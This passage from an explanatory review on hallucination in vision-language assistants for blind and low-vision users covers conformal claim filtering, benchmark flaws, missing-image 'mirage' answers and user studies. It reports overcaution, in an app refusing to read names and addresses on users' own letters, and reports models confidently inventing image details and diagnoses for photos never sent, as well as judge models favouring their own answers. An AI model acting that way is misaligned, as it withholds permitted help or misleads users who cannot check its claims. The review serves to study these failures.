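With the correct procedure and a 10% limit, crops increased the share of these claims that the method could keep from 23% to 32%. With a 5% limit, they reduced it from 14% to 6%. The version with crops has more settings to try, so it needs a larger safety margin, and at 5% the larger margin removed more claims than the crops added.

The researchers wrote these 3,000 claims themselves. In a more realistic test, LLaVA-1.5 described 1,563 images in its own words, and a program picked out the COCO objects mentioned in each description. Xu and colleagues then chose one mentioned object per image at random, because several claims about one photo would not be independent. Of these claims, 20.6% were hallucinated. The table shows how many the method could keep with 90% confidence that the error rate among the kept claims was within the limit.

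| Limit on the error rate | Claims kept, without crops | Claims kept, with crops |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 24% | 34% |
| 20% | 75% | 74% |

The 20% limit requires only a slight reduction in errors, since the error rate was just above 20% before any filtering. At 10%, the crops help, but the method still drops at least 57% of the true claims. Out of 1,000 claims, about 794 would be true, and the method would keep only 340 claims in total. A less strict version kept 67% of claims at the same limit, but it exceeded the limit in 17% of the splits, and Xu and colleagues don't describe it as guaranteed.

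The free-form test covered only objects, not colours, numbers, positions or actions, so its limit on the error rate doesn't apply to a whole description. In other tests, the score was close to guessing for colours and counts, and the method kept none of those claims. For "left of" and "right of", mirroring the photo makes a true claim false, and comparing the claim's probability before and after mirroring raised the AUROC from 0.57 to 0.77. Turning photos upside down to check "above" and "below" didn't work, probably because VLMs rarely encounter upside-down scenes.

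### What the average hides

All these guarantees concern an average over cases like those in the calibration set. Suppose 90% of the photos show bright kitchens, where 5% of the kept claims are false, and 10% show dark ones, where 55% are false. The average is

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.10

so the assistant meets a 10% limit, but someone whose kitchen is always dark gets more false claims than true ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and note that it could lead to unequal treatment of groups of patients. A developer could set a separate threshold for dark photos, but this only works for groups that someone has thought of and that the system can recognise.

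The average can also hide differences between claims in the same answer. Suppose 100 claims pass the filter. Eighty are obvious, and two of them are false. The other twenty only just pass, and eight of them are false. The overall error rate is 10%, but a claim close to the threshold has a 40% chance of being wrong. Labeling each claim "90% reliable", or treating any single answer as having a 10% chance of error, would therefore be a mistake.

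A new camera or a new home creates a further problem, because the photos may no longer resemble the calibration set. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which applies conformal methods to filtering email, gives a formula for the damage:

error rate ≤ α + ε

Here ε is the total variation distance between the old and new cases, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. If α is 0.10 and ε is 0.15, the limit rises to 25%. A developer will rarely know ε. According to the paper, monitoring can reveal signs of a shift but doesn't restore the guarantee.

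Experiments with text show that a threshold can miss its target error rate by a wide margin when the data differ from those used to set it. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) reports that a threshold set on arithmetic problems for a 5% error rate had a 14.8% error rate on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) also reports that filtering became unreliable when the calibration claims came from a different source than the test claims.

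The false claims in the calibration set can also be too easy to detect. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), a threshold set using plainly unrelated evidence caught far fewer false claims than it was set to catch when the evidence was on topic but didn't support the claim. The equivalent for images would be to calibrate with randomly chosen absent objects, such as a giraffe in a kitchen, and then rely on the threshold to catch a false claim that the kitchen contains a chair.

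Users' requests can change the mix of claims in the answers, even if the photos stay the same. The calibration answers for the COCO photos came from a request for a detailed description. A blind user who asks for the smallest objects first will get a different mix of claims, probably with more errors. The developer can also invalidate the guarantee by updating the VLM, and Atabuzzaman and colleagues recommend calibrating again after every such change.

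Declining inputs that look unfamiliar is a partial defence. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), which translates written instructions into formal logic, compares each instruction with the calibration set and passes the unusual ones on untranslated. A multimodal assistant could do the same with photos, although no such filter can detect every shift.

### How silence meets the limit

An assistant that never says anything has an error rate of zero, so it satisfies any limit of the kind that ConfLVLM and IntroConformal use. This also affects the published error rates, because the empty answers dilute them. With LLaVA-1.5 on COCO, 10.2% of ConfLVLM's answers contained a false claim, but 57% were empty. Among the answers that said something, the rate was

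10.2 / 43 ≈ 24%

For IntroConformal, the corresponding figure is 9 out of 75, or 12%. A user who receives an answer cares more about these rates than the ones the methods control. Xu and colleagues avoid the dilution by counting errors only among the claims their method keeps. The method still outputs nothing if no threshold meets the limit, as happened with a 5% limit.

None of the three methods counts omissions as errors. Li and colleagues explicitly exclude them. If the filter drops the knife from an answer to a parent, the error rate stays the same or falls. To include omissions, a developer would need labels for everything in each calibration photo as well as for the claims in the answer.

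### Building in the option to decline

A developer can prompt a model to decline when the evidence is weak, or can have code block the answer. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, compared these options on 50 text questions with three older OpenAI models. The code computed

S = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

where A measures whether the model gives the same answer several times, P whether the answer survives a rewording of the question, and C how many of its words appear in the supplied text. It blocked the answer if S was above 0.55, a threshold that carries no statistical guarantee.

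With the prompt alone, GPT-4o gave no unsupported answers, but it declined one of the ten questions that it could have answered. With the code alone, it answered all ten, but it also answered 70% of the questions on which two sources contradicted each other, which it should have declined. It picked one source and followed it throughout, so its answers were consistent and used words from the text. With both methods, it gave no unsupported answers but still declined the one question it could have answered.

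On another 100 questions with no supporting text, the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo followed the prompt to decline only 62 times, while the code blocked all 100 answers. The code's result was easy to achieve, since C is always zero when there is no text, and a program could have simply checked whether the text was empty. The test is small and has no images, but it suggests that the two methods fail in different situations.

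Two cameras in a home can produce a conflict similar to the one between the contradictory sources. If one camera's detector reports a knife on the table and the other's reports none, a VLM might give the same one of those reports every time, and a consistency check would let the answer through. Code that compares the two records before the model writes anything could catch the conflict, and the assistant could then tell the parent that only one camera detected a knife.

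## Comparing grounded answers with free-form answers

A restricted assistant can get an excellent hallucination score by saying very little. On many tests, a free-form vision-language model can pick the right answer from the wording of the question without using the image. A comparison that allows either shortcut is a poor guide to which assistant better describes a scene such as a kitchen.

### What CHAIR leaves out

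CHAIR covers only COCO's 80 kinds of object. Suppose a restricted assistant, whose detector recognizes only those 80 kinds, names the person, the table and the cup in the invented kitchen photo. A VLM names the same three things and adds a corkscrew and a tea towel, which are in the photo, and a kettle, which isn't. None of the additions is among the 80, so both answers get a CHAIR-i of 0/3 and the same coverage. The VLM gets no credit for its two correct additions and no penalty for the kettle. The restricted assistant gets no penalty for leaving out objects its detector has no label for.

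CHAIR can misscore answers that state what an assistant did not detect, because it matches words against a list of synonyms without interpreting the sentence around them. It counts "I did not detect a knife" as a mention of a knife. If the photo has no knife, this true statement counts as a hallucination. If there is a knife, the same sentence raises coverage, although the assistant missed it.

COCO's photos have also been public for more than a decade, and developers train both detectors and VLMs on them. Geigle and colleagues objected that the models in earlier studies had already been trained on the test images, and that objection applies to both systems here. If only one system was trained on the test photos, that alone may explain its lead.

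### What POPE leaves out

POPE's yes/no questions don't test how an assistant chooses what to mention when it describes a kitchen. POPE also suits open-vocabulary detectors unusually well, because their job is to look for named objects. As with Woodpecker, a restricted assistant's POPE score mostly reflects how well its detector works, and it doesn't measure whether the assistant gets verbs, positions or colours right.

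A yes/no test also doesn't allow for answers like "I have no current view of the kitchen". Suppose two assistants are each asked 100 questions. The first gets 90 right and 10 wrong, while the second gets 80 right and 2 wrong, and declines to answer 18. If the tester counts refusals as errors, the first scores 90% and the second 80%. But the second was wrong on only 2.4% of the questions it answered, compared with 10% for the first, so the parent of a toddler might well prefer it.

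Some POPE questions are also easy to guess without the image. People appear in a large share of COCO's photos and toasters in very few, so an assistant could beat chance on the random questions by answering yes to "person" and no to "toaster". The popular and adversarial questions mostly remove this advantage, which is a good reason to report the three sets separately.

### Why a hallucination rate needs coverage beside it

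A low CHAIR score may reflect only how little an assistant says, as Ren and colleagues' random deletions showed, so it should be reported with a coverage figure. But coverage gives every object the same weight, so leaving out a napkin lowers it as much as leaving out a knife. A tester who cares about the difference has to decide beforehand which objects matter for each question and report coverage of those objects separately.

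### Describing images that never arrived

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) studied the free-form shortcut by removing the images. They call an answer a mirage if it describes, without expressing doubt, an image the model never received. This differs from hallucinating a chair in a description of a real photo, because in a mirage there is no photo.

The Phantom-0 test has 200 open questions in 20 categories, such as "What is the license plate number shown?" The researchers sent each question without an image or any hint that one was missing. The frontier models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas plate number for one question and said a crowd contained exactly 98 people for another. Asked about a microscope slide, GPT-5 reported kidney tissue and Claude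 Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle.

GPT-5 also served as the judge. It counted a response as a mirage if the response neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. This would include confident answers from general knowledge that contained no visual detail, so the true share of invented descriptions may be somewhat lower. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently, though not necessarily better, since some recent versions in the study had higher mirage rates than their predecessors.

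In a separate experiment, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe a medical image and give a diagnosis, 200 times for each of five kinds of image. The prompt said that one image was attached, but none was. "Normal" and responses without a diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together were more common. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Someone whose photo of a mole fails to upload could thus receive a diagnosis of skin cancer.

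A restricted assistant can easily rule out this failure by checking in code, before any model runs, that an image arrived. This check matters most when the sensor is itself a VLM, as in VISTA. If the image gets lost between the two programs, the sensor could describe an imaginary photo, and the reasoner couldn't detect the error.

### Good scores without the image

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images, and computed

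mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and medical benchmarks were towards the top of that range.

This ratio overstates the problem because it doesn't subtract lucky guesses. The VQA-RAD benchmark consists of yes/no questions about X-rays and other scans. A model that gets 75% right with the images would have a mirage score of 67% if it guessed at random without them. On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical test with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 43.9% without images and 65.5% with them, which also gives a ratio of 67%. Random guessing would score 20%, and subtracting that from both figures lowers the ratio to 53%, which is still high for a test of visual understanding.

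For three of the benchmarks, the paper gives the number of questions that three models answered correctly without images. The first column of figures below shows those counts as percentages. The last column covers a cleaned version of each benchmark, described later.

| Benchmark and model | No images | With images | With images, cleaned benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 44% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
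| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32% | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 44% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 48% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 45% | 81.0% | 72.8% |

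One of the paper's main claims is that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. These figures contradict that claim in two cases. Gemini 3 Pro scored 32% without images on MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, and gained 37 points with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 38% without images and gained 40 points. The counts may come from a separate run, but they still suggest that the strongest of the three models also relied most on the images.

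ReXVQA is a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public training questions without the X-rays. On the held-out test, it scored higher than all the frontier models and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. Since the model had no access to the X-rays, its score must come from patterns in the questions and answer options. The comparison with frontier models is uneven because the small model was trained on the benchmark's own questions. The result shows that a model can get a high ReXVQA score from text alone, but it doesn't show that the other models got their scores that way.

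### Explicit guessing

Benchmark designers often look for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and to guess. They then discard the questions it gets right. MMMU-Pro, a test of university subjects, was filtered to remove questions that text-only models could solve, yet the models in the table still got nearly half of it right without images.

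Asadi and colleagues suspected that the instruction to guess changes how a model behaves. They gave GPT-5.1 the same questions twice without images. In one condition, it received only the question. In the other, they also told it that the image had been removed and asked it to take its best guess and write down its reason. The instruction to guess lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks in the table. Within MMMU-Pro, the model did better without the instruction in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two.

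The researchers suggest that a model told to guess reasons cautiously from what the question states, while a model that behaves as if it had an image also draws on subtler patterns learned from similar questions. This would explain why naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's score without images. A simpler explanation is that any extra instruction can lower a score, and the experiment used only one model and one wording. The researchers acknowledge that they have not identified the internal mechanism. Whatever the mechanism, removing the questions a model answers correctly when told to guess still leaves some that it can answer without the image.

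### B-Clean and its side effects

Their remedy, B-Clean, compares a particular group of models on whatever is left of an existing benchmark after three steps:

1. Run every model on all the questions without images and without mentioning that they are missing.
2. Remove each question that at least one of the models answered correctly.
3. Run the models on the remaining questions with the images.

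An optional extra step trains a text-only model on the benchmark's patterns and also removes the questions that it gets right.

B-Clean removed about three quarters of each benchmark, leaving 240 of 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro. Not all of the removed questions were faulty. If three models guess independently among five options, the chance that at least one is right is

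1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49

so the procedure would remove about half of a perfect benchmark.

The remaining questions are also a biased sample. B-Clean keeps only questions that all the models got wrong without the image, so it favours those whose text suggests a wrong answer. A model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score zero. This probably helps explain why GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. Asadi and colleagues therefore warn against treating the scores as absolute measures or comparing them with those of models outside the group.

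Two models also swapped ranks on two of the three benchmarks. On the cleaned MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads GPT-5.1 by 1.1 points, or about five questions, which could easily be chance. GPT-5.1 originally led by eight points, and the loss of that lead is better evidence that some of it did not come from vision.

*Mirage* treats answers without images as a single phenomenon, but cleaning the questions may address only part of it. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) propose that some mirages come straight from the text, while in others the model builds an internal representation of an image that doesn't exist. To look for signs of this, they reworded questions to get pairs of responses from a model, one matching its answer without the image and one it would not give without the image. They then trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity. A linear classifier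 identified mirage-like answers 57% to 75% of the time from a single response, depending on the model and benchmark, and 71% to 97% of the time from the difference between the two responses in a pair.

The labels are a weak point because a model can process an X-ray thoroughly and still reach the answer it would have guessed without the image, and that response would be labeled mirage-like. Ben-Levi and colleagues describe the two kinds of mirage as a hypothesis and leave the causal test to later work.

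### Why missing-image rates differ

Small changes to the test can shift the mirage rate substantially. When Asadi and colleagues added an instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data", most models' rates rose to between 90% and 100%. Evaluations commonly include this instruction, which normally improves accuracy when there is an image. Stating that the message had one attachment also raised the rates considerably.

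Results also depend on how testers access the model. Phantom-0 used the programming interfaces that developers build on. In the companies' own chat applications, the same models detected the missing image more often, though the sentence about an attachment largely removed this difference. The applications probably add instructions or checks.

OpenAI also ran a missing-image test for GPT-5 in August 2025. A developer can compare its failure rate with Phantom-0's only if both tests used similar questions, prompts and access to the model, and counted the same responses as failures. For example, multiple-choice questions can lead a model to answer when it would have said the image was missing in a free-form reply. A lower failure rate from one model to the next on the same test is better evidence of progress than a difference in rates between two tests.

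A program can also look for mirages while an assistant is running. Asadi and colleagues cite a companion study on heart images in which a coordinating program compared each model's answers with those it gave without the image. They report that this reduced the system's mirage rate to zero and preserved its diagnostic accuracy, although the individual models still produced mirages.

### Scoring claims with code

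Restricted assistants that output their claims as data are easier to score than free-form ones, because a program can compare each claim with the correct value without another model to judge the wording. *CityOS*, by Kulshrestha, Globocnik and Mittal, describes a system of this kind called GroundingEval. Its scenes come from CARLA, a driving simulator, and from a room fitted with sensors.

A first checker compares what each scenario was supposed to contain with what the recording contains. Some fields must match exactly, while the system allows minor differences in others and records them. If a simulated street was meant to have three pedestrians and has two, the system discards the scenario before testing anything on it. A second checker compares each claim made by an assistant called TellMe with the correct values at the relevant moment. It returns one of five verdicts, including one for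 abstention, along with the evidence.

For the kitchen, such a check might look like this (the records and verdict names are invented):

| Claim | Correct value at 14:02 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| cup, count = 1 | 1 | correct |
| knife, count = 0 | 1 | wrong |
| cup, left of oven | cup, right of oven | wrong |
| person, holding = "unknown" | cup | abstained |

Repeating the check gives the same result, and the check shows whether an assistant has trouble with counts, positions or events. Kulshrestha and colleagues also grade a question's difficulty by the number of conditions it combines. "Is there a car?" has one condition, while "How many red cars passed before the bus?" combines a count, an attribute and an order in time. They grade scene complexity separately, using features such as crowding and weather.

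A simulator's program places every object in the scene, so anything missing from its list is absent. Unlike with a collection of photographs, testers can therefore score "There is no knife" and count omissions without relying on human labels. The smart room's reference values are less reliable because they come from sensor data. If the assistant reads the same sensors, its answers and the reference values may contain the same error.

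The method also doesn't extend easily to free-form answers. To score "A couple of people are hanging around by the door", some component has to turn the sentence into a count, a place and perhaps an activity. That component will usually be a language model, and its mistakes will count against only the free-form assistant.

### Failure types that include silence

Answers for blind users can fail in many ways that have nothing to do with invented objects. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VIABLE*, sort such failures into twelve types. Five of them bear directly on this comparison, shown here with invented answers about the kitchen:

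| Failure type | Example |
|---|---|
| Entity or attribute error | "There is a bowl on the table." |
| Evidence omission | The answer lists the table and the cup but not the knife. |
| Unjustified inference | "The person is about to make dinner." |
| Failure to seek clarification | The photo is blurred, and the assistant answers firmly instead of suggesting another one. |
| Redundant output | The user has to listen to a description of the wallpaper before hearing about the knife. |

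A restricted assistant will probably omit more, while a free-form one will probably make more unjustified inferences and include more redundant detail. A score that covers both kinds of failure is fairer than CHAIR alone.

*VIABLE* tests whether VLMs can judge an assistant's answers, rather than testing the assistants themselves. Many researchers use VLMs in place of expensive human judges. Zhao and colleagues took good answers about videos of walking, indoor scenes and handling objects, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 insert one or two specific failures into each. Two of the researchers checked 200 of the altered answers and found the intended failure in 94.8% of them and an unintended one in 6.8%. The VLMs then had to name the failures.

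The best of seven judges, GPT-5.4, identified a single inserted failure in 52.6% of cases, even though it could name two types each time. The best open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, did so in 24.6%. When an answer contained two failures, GPT-5.4 identified both only 20.6% of the time. Evidence omission was among the hardest types for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to detect. A model acting as judge is therefore likely to miss evidence omission, which is the main fault of a restricted assistant.

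Another bias, a judge's preference for longer answers, could work against the restricted assistant. Given a good answer and the same answer with padding, MiniCPM-V4.5-8B chose the padded one in 80.3% of pairs, regardless of the order, while GPT-5.4 did so in 2.9%. A comparison judged by MiniCPM-V4.5-8B would reward free-form answers simply for being longer.

GPT-5.4 also preferred its own answer to the reference answer in 94.2% of pairs. Zhao and colleagues treat this as bias, although some of its answers may have been better. Either way, testers shouldn't have a model judge its own free-form answers against those of a restricted system.

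The researchers improved their judges by giving them evidence from Grounding DINO and several other vision tools, and by having them check for one group of failures at a time. GPT-5.4's accuracy on single failures rose by 2 to 6 points, depending on the videos. In a small trial, two blind or low-vision people compared answers that a model had revised using feedback from either the improved judge or the ordinary one. They preferred the answers revised with the improved judge's feedback in 67.5% of comparisons and those revised with the ordinary judge's in 17.5%, but they couldn't check the answers against the videos.

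This remedy creates a new problem when the assistant can only mention what its detector reports. If the assistant and the judge both use Grounding DINO, they will miss any knife it fails to detect, and the judge will not catch the error.

### Finding the red bottle

Researchers can also compare assistants by timing people on a task. Singh, Bhanushali and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting the blind to reach daily objects using smart glasses*, built glasses that run an open-vocabulary detector on live video. The wearer names an object aloud, and stereo tones indicate its direction as the wearer's head moves. Five blindfolded people used these glasses and Ray-Ban Meta glasses, whose built-in assistant describes scenes in conversation, to reach things such as a red bottle or an empty chair. They took an average of 53 seconds with the detector and 126 seconds with the Meta glasses.

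*From White Canes to Edge AI*, a survey by Zandi, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), reports that an analysis of the transcripts attributed part of the gap to the free-form assistant's false statements about where things were. In one trial, the assistant sent a participant to the wrong side of the room for about four minutes. Zandi and colleagues caution that one study with five participants doesn't support a general conclusion.

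The larger problem is that the two pairs of glasses differ in much more than whether their output is restricted to what the sensors detect. One gives continuous tones that change with every turn of the head, while the other gives sentences after a delay. Singh and colleagues credit their result to active guidance, which VLMs typically lack. A free-form assistant with the same tones might have done nearly as well. The participants were also sighted, and people with years of experience searching without sight may use both devices differently.

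*NaviSense* (2025) describes a similar test with 12 people with visual impairments, who had to retrieve a milk carton, party cups and a box of pasta from a shelf. They used the NaviSense phone app, the Ray-Ban Meta glasses and Be My AI, an app that describes photos. These are the average times:

| Stage | Be My AI | Ray-Ban Meta | NaviSense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating the object | 48.2 s | 21.5 s | 15.9 s |
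| Reaching it and picking it up | 16.0 s | 19.4 s | 15.9 s |
| Total | 64.2 s | 40.8 s | 31.8 s |

NaviSense was the fastest, but it identifies objects with a VLM and adds a laser-based distance sensor, so it isn't a purely restricted system either. Its whole advantage over Be My AI comes from the first stage. The gap between the two free-form assistants (23 seconds) is also larger than the gap between NaviSense and the faster of them (9 seconds). In such tasks, the speed and form of a device's answers may matter more than whether a detector limits their content.

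VISTA's comparison with an end-to-end model is better controlled because both approaches used the same VLM, but it measured only accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

### A fair test

A fair test would use new photos that neither system could have trained on, and keep them private so that later models can't train on them either. People would label everything in each photo that a user might ask about, including small objects, positions and actions, and mark what matters most for each question. Both systems should use the same models wherever possible, as in VISTA's evaluation. Otherwise, a difference between two language models can be mistaken for an effect of grounding.

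The tester should then compare the assistants at the same coverage. Lowering the detector's threshold makes a restricted assistant say more, and a request for a shorter answer makes a free-form one say less. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Assistant and setting | Coverage | False claims among all claims |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted, threshold 0.5 | 55% | 4% |
| Restricted, threshold 0.3 | 70% | 11% |
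| Free-form, short answers | 55% | 6% |
| Free-form, ordinary answers | 70% | 9% |

At 55% coverage, the restricted assistant's advantage is only two points, and at 70% the free-form assistant is better, so a developer's choice would depend on how much users need the assistant to tell them. Comparing only the first and last rows, which might be the two default settings, would miss this and suggest that restriction more than halves the rate of false claims.

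To distinguish false-claim rates of 4% and 6%, the tester needs about 1,900 independent claims from each assistant, given the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of finding a real difference. Claims about the same photo aren't independent, so the tester needs well over a thousand photos. People should judge the claims without knowing which assistant made them. False claims about actions and positions should be counted separately, because an assistant that never mentions actions can't get them wrong.

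Next, the tester would repeat the questions with no image, with a black image and with a photo of another room. Every component should run in these trials, since a mirage can start in a sensor as well as in the model that writes the answer. The tester should use the finished product's prompts, because the mirage rate depends heavily on them. An assistant passes if it reports that it has no usable view of the kitchen. With the photo of the wrong room, it should describe that room, even if the question mentions a stove.

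The last part of the test would degrade the sensors in steps, by dimming the photos, blurring them, covering part of the lens, delaying frames or disconnecting a depth camera. The thresholds must stay fixed, because nobody will adjust them when the light fails in a real kitchen. At each step, the tester would record the false claims, the coverage and how often the assistant mentions the problem. Any assistant's coverage will fall in the dark, but its rate of false claims need not rise. A free-form assistant may fill the gaps from its language prior and report a bowl on a table it can barely make out. A restricted one may wrongly say there is no knife because its detector returned an empty list.

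## What users gain and lose when an assistant says less

Blind and low-vision people often can't check an assistant's description, so both invented and missing details are harder for them to notice. They therefore have the most to gain or lose when a developer restricts what an assistant says.

### Two weeks with a camera assistant

For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues gave 20 blind and low-vision people VisionPal, an app that ran on GPT-4o, and collected diary entries about it from each person for two weeks in late 2024. The app described each photo in one sentence, and participants could then ask questions about it. They submitted 551 entries and asked 626 questions.

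About 92% of the one-sentence descriptions contained no hallucination. The model did much worse on questions, answering 22.2% incorrectly and declining to answer 10.8%. When a question was about text or graphics, 34.6% of the responses contained a hallucination. Many of these errors were hard to notice, such as a wrong address or cooking time, or a dose of 200 mg when the label showed 100 mg.

The two figures measure different tasks, so they don't show that an assistant is safer when it says less. A one-sentence description covers the most obvious things in a photo, while people typically asked about small details or wanted a label read out word for word. The score for descriptions also counted only hallucinations, so a sentence that mentioned the table and left out the knife would have received full marks.

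Participants asked follow-up questions about 68% of their photos. The researchers had kept the descriptions short partly to encourage this, so the figure doesn't measure how often a short answer is inadequate. Still, one participant wrote that getting all the information felt "like pulling teeth".

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones probably misread fewer labels. The findings on how people judged and used its answers are likely to stay relevant longer.

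### Trust without a way to check

Participants rated their satisfaction at 4.13 and their trust at 3.76 on average, on a five-point scale. Only 26 of the 446 completed entries received one of the two lowest trust ratings. If the error rate applies to all 626 questions, the model gave about 139 wrong answers. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because one entry could contain several questions, but many of the wrong answers must have been in entries that participants rated as at least somewhat trustworthy.

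Low ratings often came from people who had found out about the error. One participant gave the lowest satisfaction score after the app misread an aeroplane seat number and caused confusion during boarding. A misread dose may have no such immediate consequence. A developer who tunes an assistant to satisfaction ratings could therefore reward errors that users can't detect.

The ratings do reflect a real improvement. An earlier diary study by the same group used a captioning model that predated this kind of assistant. Only 32% of descriptions in that study received the top accuracy score, and average satisfaction was 2.76 out of 5. Users would lose a lot if a restriction made the assistant no more useful than that, even if everything it still said were true.

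How people used the answers matters more than how they rated them. The researchers had told participants not to make critical decisions based on the app alone, yet they used it to identify medicines, confirm doses and check food for allergens. All were experienced users of such apps, and some may have checked the answers in other ways. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite other research in which blind people checked answers with their other senses or asked a sighted person. But someone who can confirm by touch that an object is a cup can't check the number of milligrams printed on a box that way.

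### Asking for evidence

For *Sighted by Default*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 blind and low-vision people, seven of whom had used AI assistants. All seven complained about unreliable answers. One said the AI filled in what it couldn't see clearly and "doesn't even tell me it can't see clearly". Eleven of the 15 wanted help with the task at hand instead of a general description of the scene.

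The researchers attribute these complaints to what they call sighted-default bias, meaning that assistants behave as if the user could also see the scene. A long description suits a user who can glance around and pick out what matters, and a confident guess does less harm to a user who can look and correct it. One remedy they propose, "bounding outputs to verifiable evidence", is close to the restriction examined here.

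The system they built, VIA-Agent, is less strict. Its prompt instructs a VLM to restate the user's goal and then to sort what it might say into three levels of confidence:

- It states high-confidence information directly.
- It includes medium-confidence information only if it is critical, and adds that it isn't certain.
- It leaves out low-confidence information.

The VLM estimates its own confidence, but in Verifier-Guided Decoding's tests, a model's confidence alone was a fairly weak guide to which objects it had invented. Code limits answers to 128 tokens but doesn't check their content.

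Nine blind and low-vision people tried VIA-Agent on navigation and on finding objects. They averaged 91.7 seconds per task, compared with 116.7 seconds using Doubao, a Chinese app that can talk about live video. VIA-Agent also runs on a Doubao model. Success rates were about the same, but participants needed fewer exchanges with VIA-Agent (4.3 compared with 5.9) and trusted it more. The trial is small, and the diary study is a reason not to treat higher trust as proof of better answers. Still, the results suggest that an assistant can say less without being less useful.

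That result doesn't directly apply to an assistant built to say only what its sensors detect. VIA-Agent mostly tries to leave out what the user doesn't need for the task, while a restricted assistant leaves out anything its sensors haven't recorded, even if the user needs it.

Brevity itself helps people who listen to their surroundings. Zandi and colleagues report that too much information from an electronic aid can measurably impair navigation, and that canes and guide dogs leave a traveller's hearing free for traffic and echoes. Fourteen of the 15 people Zhao and colleagues interviewed wanted audio that didn't block outside sound.

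### When a true answer is no help

An answer limited to what the sensors detect can be true but useless. Seehorn, Jammoa and colleagues (2026), in *Bespoke Visual Assistance*, mention an assistant that described the piece missing from a jigsaw puzzle only as "square". Older navigation aids with distance sensors have the same limitation. They can report that something is 80 cm ahead but not whether it is a bollard or a friend.

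Some questions don't have one correct answer that a sensor could record. A participant in the diary study made clay sculptures and asked VisionPal to describe them part by part because he wanted to know how a sighted person would interpret them. A detector might return "sculpture, 0.88", and a system strictly limited to that output couldn't offer the uncertain interpretation he was asking for.

Such varied needs are also a problem for any fixed list of records. Seehorn and colleagues gave five blind and low-vision people a tool that turned spoken or written requests into small camera programs. In two months, the participants created 37 programs, including ones for finding a booked Uber and interpreting hand gestures. They were unusually comfortable with technology, and most users won't want to design their own software. But their projects show how much a developer would miss by choosing a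 list of permitted objects in advance.

Silence can be as unhelpful as a vague answer. One interviewee in *Sighted by Default* had asked an assistant to tell him when it recognised a door, then pointed the camera at the door for a long time and got no response. The paper treats this as a problem of delay, but to the user the silence could also have meant that there was no door, that the assistant had missed it, or that the request had failed. A restricted assistant that waits for a good enough record will produce the same silence unless it reports that it is still looking.

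Refusals also caused problems in the diary study. VisionPal refused to read names and addresses in some participants' letters, but for others it read out salary information and the full names on medical labels. The first group couldn't use the app to get names and addresses from their own mail, and nobody could rely on it to protect private information.

### How certain should a warning be?

The 0.5 threshold that excludes the knife from the assistant's answer about the kitchen gives equal weight to missing a knife and giving a false warning. A parent with a toddler would probably consider missing the knife worse.

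The trade-off is easy to write down if the score can serve as a probability, which someone would first have to check. Let p be the probability that the object is there, M the harm from not mentioning it when it is, and F the harm from mentioning it when it isn't. Mentioning the object is then the better choice if

p × M > (1 − p) × F

or, after rearranging,

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a knife is as harmful as a false warning, the assistant should mention the knife when the probability that it is there exceeds 0.5. If missing it is nine times as bad, that threshold falls to 0.1.

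For a dose on a medicine label, a wrong answer may do more harm than no answer. A user who gets no answer can ask a pharmacist, but a wrong number may lead them to take the wrong dose. If a wrong number is 19 times as bad as no number, the assistant should read out the dose only when it is more than about 95% certain. That threshold would be too strict for details in a photo where a mistake does less harm, so a single threshold can't suit everything.

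Low thresholds for hazards also lead to false warnings, which people soon ignore. When an assistant mentions knives at a probability of 0.1, nine out of ten such warnings are false. The harm from each false warning therefore grows with the number of warnings. VIA-Agent's rule is a reasonable compromise, since it keeps critical claims of medium confidence and tells the user that they are uncertain. But it drops low-confidence claims even when they are critical, so it could still leave out a half-hidden knife.

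### An ambulance that nobody had called

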